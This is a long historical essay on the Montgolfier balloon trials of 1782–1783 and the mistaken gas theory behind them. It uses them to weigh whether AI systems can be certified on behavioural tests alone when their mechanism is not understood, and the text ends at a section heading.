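# Successful trials without a known mechanism: the Montgolfier balloons and the certification of AI systems

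## The balloon trials of 1782 and 1783, and the question they raise for AI

On 21 November 1783 Jean-François Pilâtre de Rozier and the marquis d'Arlandes flew over Paris in a hot-air balloon. They rose from the garden of the Château de la Muette, on the western edge of the city, stayed up by feeding straw to a fire under the balloon's open mouth, and landed about 25 minutes later. They were the first people to fly without a rope to the ground. *Aerostation*, the article on ballooning in the 1815 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, puts the distance at more than five miles. Joseph and Étienne Montgolfier, brothers from a family of paper makers at Annonay in southern France, built the balloon. They had begun their experiments a year earlier with a silk bag and some burning paper.

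Nine witnesses, including Benjamin Franklin, then the American minister to France, signed an official record of the flight. They wrote that when the pilots saw the wind carrying them towards some houses, they escaped by generating gas ("développant du gaz"). The brothers believed that burning straw and wool gave off a special light gas, which other people called Montgolfier's gas. Figuier, in *Exposition et histoire des principales découvertes scientifiques modernes* (1855), reports that the name fell out of use only after the Genevan naturalist Horace-Bénédict de Saussure showed, the following year, that heat alone was enough. Franklin already doubted that there was a special gas. In a letter to Joseph Banks, president of the Royal Society in London, printed in Rotch's *Benjamin Franklin and the First Balloons* (1907), he explained that "generating gas" meant burning more straw. He took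 the contents of the balloon for "nothing more than hot Smoke or common Air rarify'd", though he allowed that he might be mistaken. He was right. Heat thins, or rarefies, air, so a balloonful of hot air weighs less than the cold air it displaces, and the balloon can carry the difference. Marion's *Wonderful Balloon Ascents* (1870) gives an English version of the record that removes the mistake by saying that the pilots "renewed the hot air" at this point.

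Two men therefore relied on trials when they flew, and they landed safely, even though the prevailing explanation of what held them up was false. People who decide whether to approve an artificial intelligence (AI) system face a similar problem. The system can do well in many tests while its mechanism, meaning the parts and processes that produce its behaviour and how they do so, remains largely unknown even to its makers. Whether the balloons lend any support to approving such a system anyway depends a good deal on what the trials of 1782 and 1783 tested and what they left out.

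### From a silk bag to Annonay

At Avignon in November 1782, one of the brothers (Joseph in most accounts, Étienne in Figuier's) held burning paper under the open end of a small silk bag, and the bag rose to the ceiling. Outdoors it rose about 70 feet, according to *Aerostation*. Figuier gives its volume as two cubic metres. Marion gives less than 78 cubic inches, which must be a mistake, because that is little more than a litre. That much air weighs under two grams and could hardly have lifted the silk.

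This first trial showed that a balloon could rise, and the next ones tested larger balloons. One of about 650 cubic feet snapped its cords and flew off. Another, 35 feet across, climbed to about 1,000 feet and came down three quarters of a mile away. Increasing the size helped, whatever the brothers thought produced the lift, because a balloon twice as wide has eight times the volume but only four times as much cloth to carry.

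The first public trial took place at Annonay in June 1783, before the estates of the Vivarais, the local assembly. Figuier and the Canada Aviation Museum's *The Balloon Era* date it to 4 June, Marion and *Aerostation* to 5 June. The sources differ much more on the height the balloon reached. Barthélemy Faujas de Saint-Fond, the geologist who chronicled the flights and whom Marion quotes, gives 1,000 fathoms, or 6,000 feet. Figuier gives 500 metres, or about 1,640 feet. *Aerostation* gives 600 feet, which may be the 6,000 figure with a zero missing.

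Étienne's own figures for the machine are more useful. It displaced 1,980 pounds of air. The gas inside weighed 990 pounds and the machine itself 500, which left 490 pounds of lift, and eight men had to hold it down. The calculated lift is the same whether the 990 pounds are hot air or a special gas. The balloon leaked through the buttonholes that joined its panels and came down after ten minutes, so lightly that nothing broke.

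The estates sent a report to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. Figuier writes that, at the request of the minister Breteuil, the Academy appointed eight commissioners, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier and the mathematician Condorcet, and called Étienne to Paris to repeat the trial at its expense. The reports from Annonay did not identify the gas and gave only its weight, half that of common air. Without waiting to learn more, Jacques Charles, a popular lecturer on physics, filled a smaller balloon with hydrogen, which he knew was far lighter than the gas in the reports. He used money that Faujas had raised by public subscription, and released the balloon without passengers from the Champ de Mars on 27 August. Two kinds of balloon then competed for attention in Paris, and the Montgolfiers could not have correctly said what was in theirs.

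### A wrecked balloon, and the animals at Versailles

That same August, Pilâtre de Rozier asked the Academy for permission to go up in Étienne's next balloon. According to Franklin's letter of 30 August, the academicians complimented him on his zeal and courage but advised him to wait until experience had made the handling of balloons "more certain & safe". Nothing in Franklin's account suggests that they also wanted to know what the gas was.

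Étienne built the balloon in the garden of Jean-Baptiste Réveillon, a wallpaper manufacturer in the Faubourg Saint-Antoine. It was 70 feet high and made of packing-cloth with paper on both sides. On the evening of 11 September it filled in nine minutes. The next day the commissioners watched it lift about 500 pounds over a fire of 50 pounds of straw and some wool. Then a storm broke. The crew could have cut the ropes and let the balloon fly, but Étienne had promised a repeat at Versailles, so they fought to keep it on the ground. It withstood the weather for 24 hours before the paper peeled off and the balloon fell apart. The trial showed that the balloon could lift a load, and the storm exposed a weakness that no trial in fair weather would have revealed.

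*Aerostation* reports that Étienne had a replacement ready in four days and four nights. According to Marion, it was made of stronger cotton cloth. On 19 September, in front of Louis XVI and the court at Versailles, the balloon carried up a sheep, a duck and a cock, though Marion lists pigeons instead of the duck and cock that appear in nearly every other account. Some had suggested sending a man, but the king had refused to let any of his subjects take the risk. Distillations' *Artificial Clouds and Inflammable Air* explains that nobody knew whether the air high above the ground was fit to breathe, and animals could settle that question without endangering a person. A gust tore the cloth in two places before the launch, but the balloon still climbed to between 1,400 and 1,700 feet, stayed up for eight minutes and landed about two miles away.

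All three animals survived, but the cock had an injured wing, which caused much speculation until several witnesses reported seeing the sheep kick the bird before take-off (Guinness World Records, *How did burning shoes and flying sheep lead to the first hot-air balloon?*, 2026). Without those witnesses, the injury would have counted as evidence against flying, because the trial itself provided no way to tell whether height or the sheep had caused it.

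### Pilâtre de Rozier on the ropes

Étienne finished the next balloon on 10 October, adding a wicker gallery around the mouth. A man standing in the gallery could throw straw and wool onto a grate to make his own fire in the air. The balloon held 60,000 cubic feet and weighed 1,600 pounds.

It is not quite certain who went up in it first. *Who was the first to fly?*, from the British Balloon Museum and Library (BBML), quotes a newspaper report datelined Paris, 18 October, according to which Étienne had already gone up several times with Pilâtre. But the balloon historian Charles Dollfus credited Pilâtre with the first ascent, on 15 October, because the newspapers, Faujas and Étienne's own text agree on it. According to the same newspaper report, the duke of Chartres asked for a turn. Others opposed the plan, although the reporter added that there was no risk.

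On 15 October Pilâtre rose about 80 feet, as high as the ropes allowed, and stayed there for four minutes and 25 seconds. Marion writes that men of science had worried most about how a balloon would fall once its hot air ran out. This one sank gently, and it rose again a foot or two when Pilâtre jumped out. Two days later a strong wind made the balloon unsteady and the ascent less successful.

The ascents of 19 October were longer and more demanding. Pilâtre first stayed at 200 feet for six minutes with no fire in the grate. He then went up with the fire lit, to about 260 feet according to *Aerostation*. As the crew hauled the balloon down, the wind pushed it into some tall trees, and he threw on fuel to lift it clear. He also let it sink almost to the ground, then checked its fall by stoking the fire, which was the best evidence so far that a pilot could control his height by controlling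 the fire. Later he took up a passenger, Giroud de Villette, to about 325 feet for nine minutes, and then took up d'Arlandes.

The account in the *Journal de Paris*, which Marion reprints, treats the balloon's encounter with the trees as proof that a balloon does not overturn, is not destroyed by branches and does not harm its passengers. One encounter by a tethered balloon is weak evidence for such general claims, and a month later the trees at La Muette nearly provided a counterexample.

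### Permission, and the flight of 21 November

A free flight needed the king's consent. According to Marion, Louis XVI at first agreed only if two condemned criminals went up. Pilâtre was indignant that criminals should have the glory. He persuaded the duchess of Polignac to plead his case and sent d'Arlandes, who told the king that there was no danger and that he would go up himself. Guinness World Records gives the same story but places it before the tethered ascents. Marion was writing nearly ninety years later, and Franklin, who kept Banks informed at the time, mentions none of it in the letters that Rotch printed, so the story about the prisoners is best treated as unconfirmed.

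If the rest of Marion's account is right, the word of a man who had gone up in a tethered balloon persuaded the king, with some help from influence at court. The finished report by Lavoisier and his fellow commissioners at the Academy cannot have persuaded him, because History of Information, a reference site, dates it to 23 December, a month after the flight.

The crew meant to begin on 21 November with one more test on the ropes, to find out how much weight the balloon could carry, but the wind drove it against the trees along a garden walk. Franklin saw the gallery catch in the top branches while the balloon leaned over beyond them, and he expected the men to fall out or burn. The crew pulled the balloon upright by its cords, and workmen mended the tears in under two hours. The two men then took off without the weight test, which, according to *Aerostation*, the wind had prevented.

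Witnesses estimated that they reached 3,000 feet. D'Arlandes described what happened in the gallery in a letter to Faujas a week later. He heard two cracks from above, looked inside the balloon and found the south side full of holes, some of them large, their edges still burning. He put out what he could reach with a wet sponge. Two cords had broken, and the cloth was coming away from the hoop at the bottom. He told Pilâtre that they had to land, but they were over the middle of Paris, so he tested the remaining ropes. He decided they would hold, and the two men stoked the fire and flew on. They landed between two windmills beyond the edge of the city, with two thirds of their straw unused.

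None of this got into the official record. The signatories wrote that the pilots had not suffered the slightest inconvenience, and d'Arlandes told Franklin that same evening that the balloon was "very little damaged". Anyone with only the record would judge the flight a complete success, but the letter describes something closer to a fire over a city that two men managed to put out.

On 1 December, Charles made the first manned flight in a hydrogen balloon, which lasted about two hours. Hydrogen balloons soon began to replace hot-air balloons.

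### Neural networks, weights and certification

Most of the AI systems that now raise the question of approval are neural networks. A neural network is a computer program that repeats one small calculation a vast number of times, in parts called units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by another number, called a weight, then adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, such as turning any negative sum into zero. It passes the result to further units. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights or more.

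A training program, not an engineer, sets the network's weights. It starts from random weights, compares the network's output with the desired output on one batch of examples after another, and each time adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The trained weights carry out a procedure, called the learned algorithm, that gets good results on the examples. Engineers wrote the training program and the arithmetic of the units, but nobody wrote the learned algorithm, and it does not come with a description. An engineer can read every weight and redo every multiplication without finding out what the procedure is. For example, a network that sorts chest X-rays into healthy and diseased might rely on the lungs, or on a mark that one hospital prints in the corner of its films. Both procedures could score equally well on test films from the same hospitals.

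A behavioural test records what a system does without examining how it does it. Scoring the X-ray network on a set of films is a behavioural test, as was every balloon trial from Avignon to La Muette.

Certification is a responsible body's decision, based on stated evidence, that a system may be used for stated purposes under stated conditions. These operating conditions are the range of circumstances in which the body approves the system or its users expect it to work. A certificate for the X-ray network might cover adult patients and certain makes of scanner, with a doctor also reading every film. Louis XVI's consent to the November flight was a rough early form of certification. A responsible authority approved the flight for a definite purpose, and the October ascents provided evidence of a sort. The accounts mention no operating conditions, and nobody seems to have told the pilots what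 wind was too strong, or that a balloon repaired two hours earlier should not fly.

### The argument, and another way to read the trials

With these terms in place, the balloons suggest an argument about AI:

1. The balloons succeeded in their trials.
2. Their makers misunderstood what lifted them.
3. Letting people fly was reasonable all the same.
4. So a responsible body may approve an AI system on behavioural tests alone, even if nobody understands its mechanism.

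The historical record confirms that the Montgolfier brothers' trials were broadly successful, although one balloon fell apart in the rain and another caught fire in the air. It also confirms that the brothers misunderstood why their balloons rose. AI developers mostly have an incomplete explanation of why their systems work, whereas the brothers had a wrong one. This difference matters little to the argument, because neither explanation is good enough to justify approval, which has to rest on the trials.

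Whether it was reasonable to let people fly is a matter of judgement. The safe landing does not settle it, because a reckless decision can turn out well. The order of the trials is a better argument for the decision. The brothers went from an empty bag to a dead load, then to animals, then to a man on a rope, so each stage put only a little more at risk than the one before. The two pilots were volunteers who had both handled the fire in the air, and they risked only themselves and the people under their flight path. The skipped weight test and the hurried repair count against the decision. Somebody could fairly hold that it was reasonable to attempt a flight that month, but not to make this one on that windy afternoon.

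Most of the dispute is about the step to AI. One can accept the history, agree that the king was right to give way, and still reject the conclusion. On this view, trials justify use only under conditions like those tested. By the middle of November the brothers had good evidence about short ascents in light wind, with a practised man at the fire. They had no evidence about rain, apart from the September wreck, and none about flights of several hours or about combining a fire and hydrogen in one aircraft, the design in which Pilâtre died in 1785. Even the flight of 21 November went beyond the tests. No ascent on the ropes had lasted more than about nine minutes or gone much above 325 feet, and the animals had reached 1,700 feet at most, with no fire on board. The free flight lasted 25 minutes, reached 3,000 feet and needed a fire for most of the way. The accounts of the October ascents mention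 no burnt cloth. The holes appeared during the free flight, the first time men had kept a fire going under the balloon for that long.

This reading is more cautious than the four-step argument, and probably closer to what the Academy had in mind when it told Pilâtre to wait. However, it can be hard to tell whether new conditions are "like" the old ones. Someone who knows that hot air lifts the balloon can work out that the difference in temperature between inside and outside matters, and that the balloon will therefore carry less on a hot day than on a cold one, but someone who believes in a gas from straw and wool will watch the fuel and may see no reason to check the thermometer. For a neural network, we mostly do not know which conditions to watch. If its developer has tested it on thousands of questions in English and a hospital wants to use it on patients' notes full of abbreviations,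 the test scores do not show whether that is a small change or a large one.

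## What the Montgolfiers thought lifted the balloon

The second step of the argument, that the makers misunderstood what lifted their balloons, rests largely on other people's accounts. One of the earliest came from Tiberius Cavallo, an Italian-born natural philosopher in London. He had firsthand experience of the subject, having sent hydrogen-filled soap bubbles up to the ceiling in 1782, some months before the silk bag rose at Avignon. In *The History and Practice of Aerostation* (1785), he wrote that Montgolfier attributed the lift to a light gas, not to the rarefaction of air. He cited Montgolfier's November 1783 speech to the Academy of Lyon, which described the balloon as an "artificial cloud" and attributed its rise partly to electricity.

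That speech is the closest thing to an explanation in the brothers' own words, but accounts disagree about who gave it. Figuier's *Histoire des principales découvertes scientifiques modernes* (1854) names Étienne. Other accounts name Joseph and date the speech to October. Étienne spent that autumn in Paris with the new balloon, so Joseph is more likely to have given it.

### Clouds, gases and electricity

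Figuier gives the fullest account of how the brothers arrived at their theory. From the family paper mill they could watch clouds forming along the Alps, and they wondered whether they could make one. They filled a light bag with steam. It rose, but the steam soon condensed, wetted the bag and brought it down. Wood smoke also failed, because it cooled before it could lift anything.

Then Étienne, on a visit to Montpellier, read a French translation of a book on different kinds of air by the English chemist Joseph Priestley. As he climbed the hill at Serrières on the way home, he realised that a light gas in a light enough bag would rise until it reached air as thin as itself. The brothers tried hydrogen, but gave it up because it leaked through their paper and was expensive to make.

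After trying a few other gases and vapours, the Montgolfiers turned to electricity. They believed it helped hold clouds up, so they tried to make a gas with electrical properties by mixing an alkaline vapour with one that was not alkaline. Chopped wool, like other animal matter, gives off alkaline fumes when it burns, and damp straw could supply the other vapour. They burned the two together under a bag, and the bag rose quickly.

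Degardin, in *Les frères Montgolfier*, adds that the brothers were convinced they had discovered a new gas, which rarefied air by electrostatic repulsion. Bodies with the same kind of charge repel each other, so charged particles in a gas would push one another apart, and a bag of a given size would hold fewer of them and weigh less. The idea was wrong but not foolish, since experiments proposed by Franklin had shown thirty years earlier that thunderclouds carry electricity, and the smoke resembled a rising cloud. Neither Figuier nor Degardin mentions any attempt to measure a charge in the smoke.

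The phrase "electric smoke", sometimes used for the brothers' theory, has no known source in the writings of the brothers or anyone who knew them. The closest phrase is Figuier's "gaz affectant des propriétés électriques", a gas with electrical properties, written seventy years after the event. Whoever first wrote "electric smoke" was probably summarizing a theory of this kind.

Figuier may also have the order of events wrong. He says the brothers worked out the electrical recipe before they flew their first successful balloon. But according to most accounts, the bag at Avignon rose over burning paper, with no wool in the fire. Even at Annonay the fuel is uncertain. Figuier reports ten pounds of damp straw and wool, but Degardin reports straw and vine shoots, which would not have produced the alkaline fumes the recipe needed. It seems at least as likely that Joseph first burned paper under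 a bag because smoke rises, and that the electrical theory came later to explain why it worked.

### Did they have hot air in mind?

Several writers credit the brothers with the right explanation. Marion says that Joseph knew the principle of hot air. Tissandier, in *La navigation aérienne* (1886), writes that aeronautics began when the Montgolfiers thought of filling a large paper bag with hot, rarefied air. According to Distillations, which draws on Joseph's later account, he was sitting by a fire in 1782 and thinking about the siege of Gibraltar. He wondered whether heated, expanding air could carry soldiers in from above.

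Some accounts include both hot air and a special gas. Degardin writes that in Gibraltar a shirt swelled over the fire and gave Joseph the idea of machines full of hot air, but a few paragraphs later says the brothers believed in their electrical gas. In Centennial of Flight's *Early Balloon Flight in Europe* (2012), the brothers watch hot air push paper bags upwards and conclude that they need to capture "a unique gas".

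The most carefully argued case that the brothers credited hot air comes from two mathematicians, Saclolo and Tou, in *Things Certain and Uncertain* (2023). They think the principle that a fixed volume of air weighs less when heated was foremost in the brothers' minds throughout. They point out that Joseph had followed the chemistry of gases for years. From 1777 or earlier, his cousin Matthieu Duret kept him informed about Priestley's experiments on oxygen and Henry Cavendish's on hydrogen. They also quote a calculation from the *Journal de Paris* that subtracts the weight of the gas in the Annonay balloon from the weight of the air it displaced.

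Neither point helps their case much. Duret was telling Joseph that chemists kept finding new gases, one of them very light, which would have made Joseph more inclined to think that he had found another. The calculation comes out the same for any light gas, so it shows that the brothers understood why such a gas lifts a bag, but it doesn't show what they thought had made the gas light.

The older sources for the view that the brothers credited hot air are weaker still. Marion's version of the November record has "hot air" where the French has "gas", so the book is hard to trust on this point. Tissandier's remark is a single sentence in a preface, and it may use the terms of 1886 to describe what the brothers did rather than what they thought. Joseph's fireside story is weaker evidence because he told it after everyone knew that hot air lifted the balloon.

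Testimony from 1783, on the other hand, suggests that the Montgolfiers thought a distinct gas lifted the balloon. Faujas de Saint-Fond's *Description des expériences de la machine aérostatique de MM. de Montgolfier* included a memoir on hydrogen and on the gas "qu'ont employé MM. de Montgolfier" (that the Montgolfiers used), as though these were two substances of the same sort. Étienne also used the word "gas" in his description of the Annonay flight, an English translation of which appears in Bibliornament's *montgolfier report* (2008). He attributed the balloon's descent to "the loss of gas by the button-holes" and other leaks. But people used "gas" loosely at the time, and it could have meant hot air.

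The fuel is stronger evidence that the brothers thought the smoke itself mattered. Damp straw heats a balloon less well than dry straw, because some of the fire's heat goes into boiling off the water. Someone who thought that heat lifted the balloon would have looked for dry wood and a clear flame, and would have had no reason to add chopped wool. Damp straw may have been less likely to throw sparks at the paper, although none of these writers gives that as the reason.

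The standard modern history is Charles Coulston Gillispie's *The Montgolfier Brothers and the Invention of Aviation 1783–1784* (1983), which prints some of Joseph's letters. The letters that later writers often quote do not settle what he thought lifted the balloon. In 1782 he told Étienne to get taffeta and cordage and he would see "one of the most astonishing sights in the world", according to *Balloons*, an article on Encyclopedia.com. Saclolo and Tou quote him telling Duret that the chemistry Duret had taught him "only confirms me more fully in my ideas", but he does not say there what those ideas were.

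The gas reading is better on balance, and Cavallo was probably right. But both brothers knew that they needed a fire, and if Figuier is right about the wood smoke, they had seen a bag fail as its contents cooled. It was also common knowledge that air expands when heated. People who used inflated bladders as footballs warmed them at the fire to restore their bounce. The brothers seem to have missed that warm air was enough by itself, and to have thought that the fire worked by producing a gas.

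The Montgolfiers may also never have had one settled theory. The 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, reports that they found in 1782 that "either the smoke or some vapour emitted from the fire" rose and took the bag with it. They may not have been able to say more at the time. Faujas's second volume, published in 1784 with memoirs by the Montgolfiers and others, covered the expansion of air and the effects of heat, so opinion was already changing. If Degardin has the electrical theory right, the explanations "a gas" and "rarefaction" overlap, because the brothers' gas was supposed to lift the balloon by rarefying air.

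### What they did understand

The Montgolfiers had some idea of how a balloon works. To explain it, they had to understand buoyancy, the density of whatever was in the bag, and the cause of that density. They understood buoyancy much better than the cause of the density.

The Montgolfiers were right about buoyancy, which Archimedes had explained for water about two thousand years earlier. Because of it, they made the balloon large and its cloth light.

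The Montgolfiers estimated that the gas in the balloon was half as dense as common air. The estimate was probably not very good, but Étienne could use it to work out roughly what a balloon of a given size would carry.

They had the cause wrong, and "mechanism unknown" is a fair description of the Montgolfier balloon only in this last respect.

Jacques Charles built a balloon that flew without understanding how the Montgolfiers' balloon worked. In one account, he chose hydrogen simply because it was lighter than the gas described in the reports from Annonay. Distillations says instead that he first assumed the Montgolfiers had used hydrogen, because he did not know that heated air could expand enough to lift such a machine. In both accounts, he relied on buoyancy and the density of hydrogen. He could not have improved a hot-air balloon this way without also knowing that temperature mattered.

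This narrows the second step of the argument about AI. The brothers misunderstood why the balloon's contents were light, but they understood why light contents lift a balloon, and they could calculate the lift before launch. The developer of a neural network knows exactly how each unit multiplies and adds, but has no comparably simple calculation that gives the finished network's error rate on a hospital's patients. The balloons are therefore a case of partial understanding, and anyone who cites them to support approving a less well understood system needs a further argument.

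### Étienne's figures for Annonay

Étienne calculated that the balloon displaced 1,980 pounds of air. Subtracting 990 pounds for the gas and 500 for the machine left 490 pounds of net lift.

The *Journal de Paris*, as translated by Saclolo and Tou, gives different figures for the same balloon: 2,156 pounds of air, 1,078 of gas, 500 for the globe, and a lift of 578 pounds. The figures for air and gas are about nine per cent higher than Étienne's, but the weight of the globe is the same. The most likely reason is that somebody used a different value for the weight of a cubic foot of air. A globe 35 feet across holds about 22,400 cubic feet, so Étienne's figure for air works out to 0.088 pounds per cubic foot and the newspaper's to 0.096.

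In both versions the gas weighs exactly half as much as the air. This figure probably wasn't measured, since a measurement would be unlikely to give such a round number, and Étienne himself wrote only that it was "nearly half". The fact that eight men held the balloon down does little to confirm the lift of 490 pounds. That comes to about 61 pounds a man, which is believable, but eight men could also have held a balloon that pulled half or twice as hard.

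### From temperature to lift

Someone who knows that heat causes the lift can calculate the density of the air inside the balloon instead of guessing it, using Charles's law, which Jacques Charles formulated in 1787. Distillations states that, at constant pressure, the volume of a fixed weight of gas is proportional to its absolute temperature (degrees Celsius plus 273). Air that expands to twice its volume is half as dense. The law applies to a hot-air balloon because the balloon is open at the bottom, so the pressure inside is nearly the same as outside.

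Call the weight of the displaced air *W*, the weight of the machine *M*, and the absolute temperatures outside and inside *T*(out) and *T*(in). The air inside then weighs *W* × *T*(out) / *T*(in), and what is left over for lifting is:

Net lift = *W* × (1 − *T*(out) / *T*(in)) − *M*

This assumes the balloon held only hot air. As Figuier points out, smoke makes the contents somewhat heavier, so the smoke the brothers favoured reduced the lift.

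With Étienne's figures of 1,980 pounds for *W* and 500 for *M*, and air at 15 °C outside, the formula gives these results:

| Average temperature inside | Weight of the air inside | Net lift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 1,529 lb | −49 lb (stays on the ground) |
| 112 °C | about 1,480 lb | about 0 (just floats) |
| 150 °C | 1,348 lb | 132 lb |
| 200 °C | 1,206 lb | 274 lb |
| 303 °C | 990 lb | 490 lb |

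The air in the balloon therefore had to reach about 112 °C for the balloon to leave the ground. According to History of Information, the brothers discovered that air at 100 °C was thin enough for lifting. That could be true of a lighter balloon, but at that temperature this one would have had about 50 pounds too little lift.

How hot the air inside must be depends on the weather. When the outside air is at 0 °C, the same balloon floats with the air inside at about 86 °C. On a 30 °C summer day, the air inside must reach about 140 °C, because the air the balloon displaces is already less dense and the air inside has to be thinner still.

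A balloon can also gain some lift without a fire. The 1797 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* describes a hydrogen balloon at Dijon that was standing in the open, filled with common air as a trial. The thermometer read 120 °F inside and 84 °F outside, even in the sun. By the formula, the air in the balloon was about 6 per cent lighter than the air around it. The same difference would have given Étienne's globe a little under 120 pounds of upward force, less than a quarter of what it needed, but a balloon with a lighter skin would have come much closer to floating, as the observers at Dijon suspected.

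The last row of the table casts doubt on Étienne's figures. For the gas to weigh half as much as air, the inside of the balloon would have had to average about 303 °C, but the balloon was lined with paper, which catches fire at around 230 °C. The air just above the fire may briefly have reached 303 °C, but the air throughout the balloon cannot have. The true lift at Annonay must therefore have been well below 490 pounds. Even a generous average of 200 °C would have given little more than half of that.

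Mathematicians could have raised this objection before the end of the century. By the 1790s they reckoned that air expands by about one five-hundredth for each degree Fahrenheit, so that doubling its volume takes 484 to 500 degrees of extra heat (the modern figure, starting from 15 °C, is about 519). They judged this far beyond what was practical in a balloon. Ten years earlier, Cavallo had been less demanding and wrote that experience roughly confirmed the calculation. But the flight at Annonay could confirm only that the balloon pulled hard and rose, which it would also have done at 150 or 200 °C.

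The mistake was dangerous because anyone who relied on Étienne's figure would have expected the balloon to carry more than it could. Hanging weights on a balloon shows how much it can lift, whatever is inside, but the crew had to skip that test on 21 November.

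## How a wrong explanation passed every trial

Hanging weights on a balloon would have corrected Étienne's figure for the lift, but it would not have shown whether smoke or heat raised the balloon. The other trials of 1783 had the same limitation, because each Montgolfier balloon rose over a fire, which gives off both smoke and heat. Statisticians call two possible causes confounded when they occur together like this and nobody can tell from the result which is responsible.

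According to Fondation La main à la pâte, a French foundation for science teaching, the Montgolfier brothers firmly believed they had discovered a new gas once their experiment with small paper globes had worked. They had set out to make something that would rise like a cloud, and when they burned what they thought would produce it, the bag went up. They took this as confirmation, but the bag would have gone up even if the smoke had contributed nothing.

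### Why the ascents left the question open

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, shows exactly how little the brothers learned about the cause. For two rival explanations, it reads:

Odds after the trial = odds before the trial × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

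Suppose that somebody in the summer of 1783 thinks a balloon's lift is four times as likely to come from a special gas as from heat alone. Before an ascent over a smoky fire, he gives the balloon a 90 per cent chance of rising under either explanation, since balloons sometimes tear or burn. If it rises, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9, which is 1, so the odds stay at four to one in favour of the gas. Twenty more such ascents would not change them. Failures could be just as uninformative. Étienne's September balloon fell apart in the storm because wet paper peels off cloth, which would have happened with any gas inside.

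The same ascents were strong evidence that balloons worked. Someone who doubted that a balloon could carry a sheep should have changed his mind at Versailles, because the flight was likely if balloons could do it and impossible if they could not. But the ascents gave the crowd no new reason to believe the explanation about the gas.

The ratio is exactly 1 only for an observer who notes nothing but the balloon's rise. Anyone who also noted the fuel had a little more evidence. Balloons had risen over burning paper as well as over straw and wool. The 1797 edition of *Aerostation* describes a small one that carried 30 sheets of burning oiled paper in a wire frame and was out of sight within 22 minutes. If the lift needed an alkaline vapour from wool, as in the brothers' electrical recipe, none of these paper fires should have lifted a balloon. They are evidence against the recipe, but not against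 the vaguer idea that any smoky fire gives off a light gas, and a believer could switch from the recipe to that idea without noticing.

Two of the brothers' early failures look more damaging to their explanation. In Figuier's account, a bag of steam and a bag of wood smoke both stopped lifting, or never started, because their contents cooled. The failure with wood smoke comes close to showing that smoke doesn't lift without heat. However, steam is lighter than air (about five eighths of the weight, at the same temperature and pressure), and it stops lifting when it cools because it turns back into water. The brothers had therefore seen a gas that really is lighter than air work only while it was hot. They could easily have supposed that wood smoke behaved the same way, and that they needed a better smoke.

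### What the crew did, and why it worked

Most of the practical skill of flying a hot-air balloon also fits both explanations. During the November flight, according to d'Arlandes's letter, which Wonders of World Aviation, a website on the history of flight, quotes at length, Pilâtre complained that the balloon was hardly rising and called for more fire. D'Arlandes threw a truss of straw into the flames and felt the balloon lift almost at once. Someone who believed in Montgolfier's gas would say that he had made more of it, when in fact he had reheated the air. Other measures allowed the same double reading:

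| Measure | Reason on the gas theory | Actual reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feed the fire to climb | It makes new gas | It reheats the air |
| Let the fire die down to descend | Nothing replaces the gas that escapes | The air cools |
| Build a bigger balloon | The gas gains on the weight of the cloth | The hot air gains on the weight of the cloth, and also cools more slowly |
| Line the cloth with paper | It keeps the gas in | It keeps the hot air in |

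Pilâtre could learn all of this by practice, whether he believed either explanation or neither. This is the main reason the mistake did so little harm in 1783. Being wrong about a cause matters little when you can reliably control it, and the brothers could control the real cause of the lift through the fire.

### Old shoes and buttonholes

The error did show in the brothers' choice of fuel. Wonders of World Aviation remarks on the "curious emphasis" in early records on what they burned. The brothers wanted smoke, so they settled on damp straw and wool. Guinness World Records adds that by the time of the famous demonstrations they were throwing in spoiled meat and piles of old shoes, because these seemed to improve the balloon's performance.

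Burning shoes could easily have seemed to help, because leather adds heat to a fire. The weather, the state of the cloth and the size of the fire also changed from launch to launch, and with only a few launches to compare, somebody was bound to find a pattern. None of these accounts mentions a fair test, which would have used the same balloon on the same day, burned equal weights of dry straw and of shoes, and measured the pull on the ropes each time.

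Damp fuel was a mistake, but it did little harm. Boiling off a pound of water takes about a seventh of the heat that a pound of dry straw gives when it burns, so straw that is one quarter water loses only about a twentieth of its heat. A smouldering fire wastes more, because smoke is partly unburnt fuel, but the crew could make up the difference with another bundle. The damp also put a little steam, which is a light gas, into the balloon. If the 50 pounds of straw that Étienne burned for the commissioners in September were a quarter water, the steam would have added less than 8 pounds to a lift of about 500. Nobody could have noticed a gain or a loss of this size without careful weighing.

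The short flight at Annonay is a more serious case. The balloon came down after ten minutes, and Étienne blamed gas escaping through the buttonholes in his report, which is available on Bibliornament. The 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, reproduced by Today in Science History, attributes the descent to cooling. The balloon carried no fire, so the air inside soon lost its heat.

A rough calculation supports cooling as the main cause of the descent. A modern hot-air balloon loses about six watts per square metre of skin for each degree of difference between inside and outside. At that rate, air in the Annonay balloon that started at 150 °C would have cooled in less than two minutes to 112 °C, the temperature at which the balloon could only just float. Air that started at 200 °C would have taken about three minutes. After that the balloon would have sunk even with perfect seams. Étienne was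 partly right, because hot air also escapes through buttonholes, and Figuier, who knew that heat caused the lift, still blames the leaky cloth and paper for the descent. But leaks can only have shortened a flight that cooling would soon have ended anyway.

The two diagnoses call for different repairs. If the balloon lost gas, sewing up the seams and varnishing the cloth should make the same filling last much longer. If it lost heat, better seams will help only a little, and the balloon has to carry a fire. Étienne could have found out which was right by closing the buttonholes and timing another flight without a fire. Instead, he fitted the balloon he finished in October with a grate for burning straw in the air. That was the right repair for cooling, but it made equal sense to someone who thought the fire replaced lost gas, so he could not learn from its success why the first balloon had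 come down.

Even people who understood heat found it hard to explain a descent. In January 1785 Jean-Pierre Blanchard and John Jeffries crossed the English Channel in a hydrogen balloon, which kept sinking over the water and then rose higher over France than at any earlier point in the voyage. According to *Aerostation*, many people thought that the sea had attracted it. Cavallo pointed out that the same balloon had struggled to hold up two men on earlier trips, and that Blanchard and Jeffries had thrown out their clothes just before it climbed. *Aerostation* suggests that moisture settled on the balloon and chilled it as it evaporated, which would have made the gas shrink and displace less air. Cavallo's explanation needs the fewest assumptions, but one crossing could not show which explanation was right. A thermometer inside the balloon could at least have tested the idea about moisture.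 The Robert brothers, the instrument makers who built Charles's balloons, took such a reading on a voyage of 150 miles and found the gas at 104 °F when the air outside was at 63 °F.

### From a gas half as heavy as air to hydrogen

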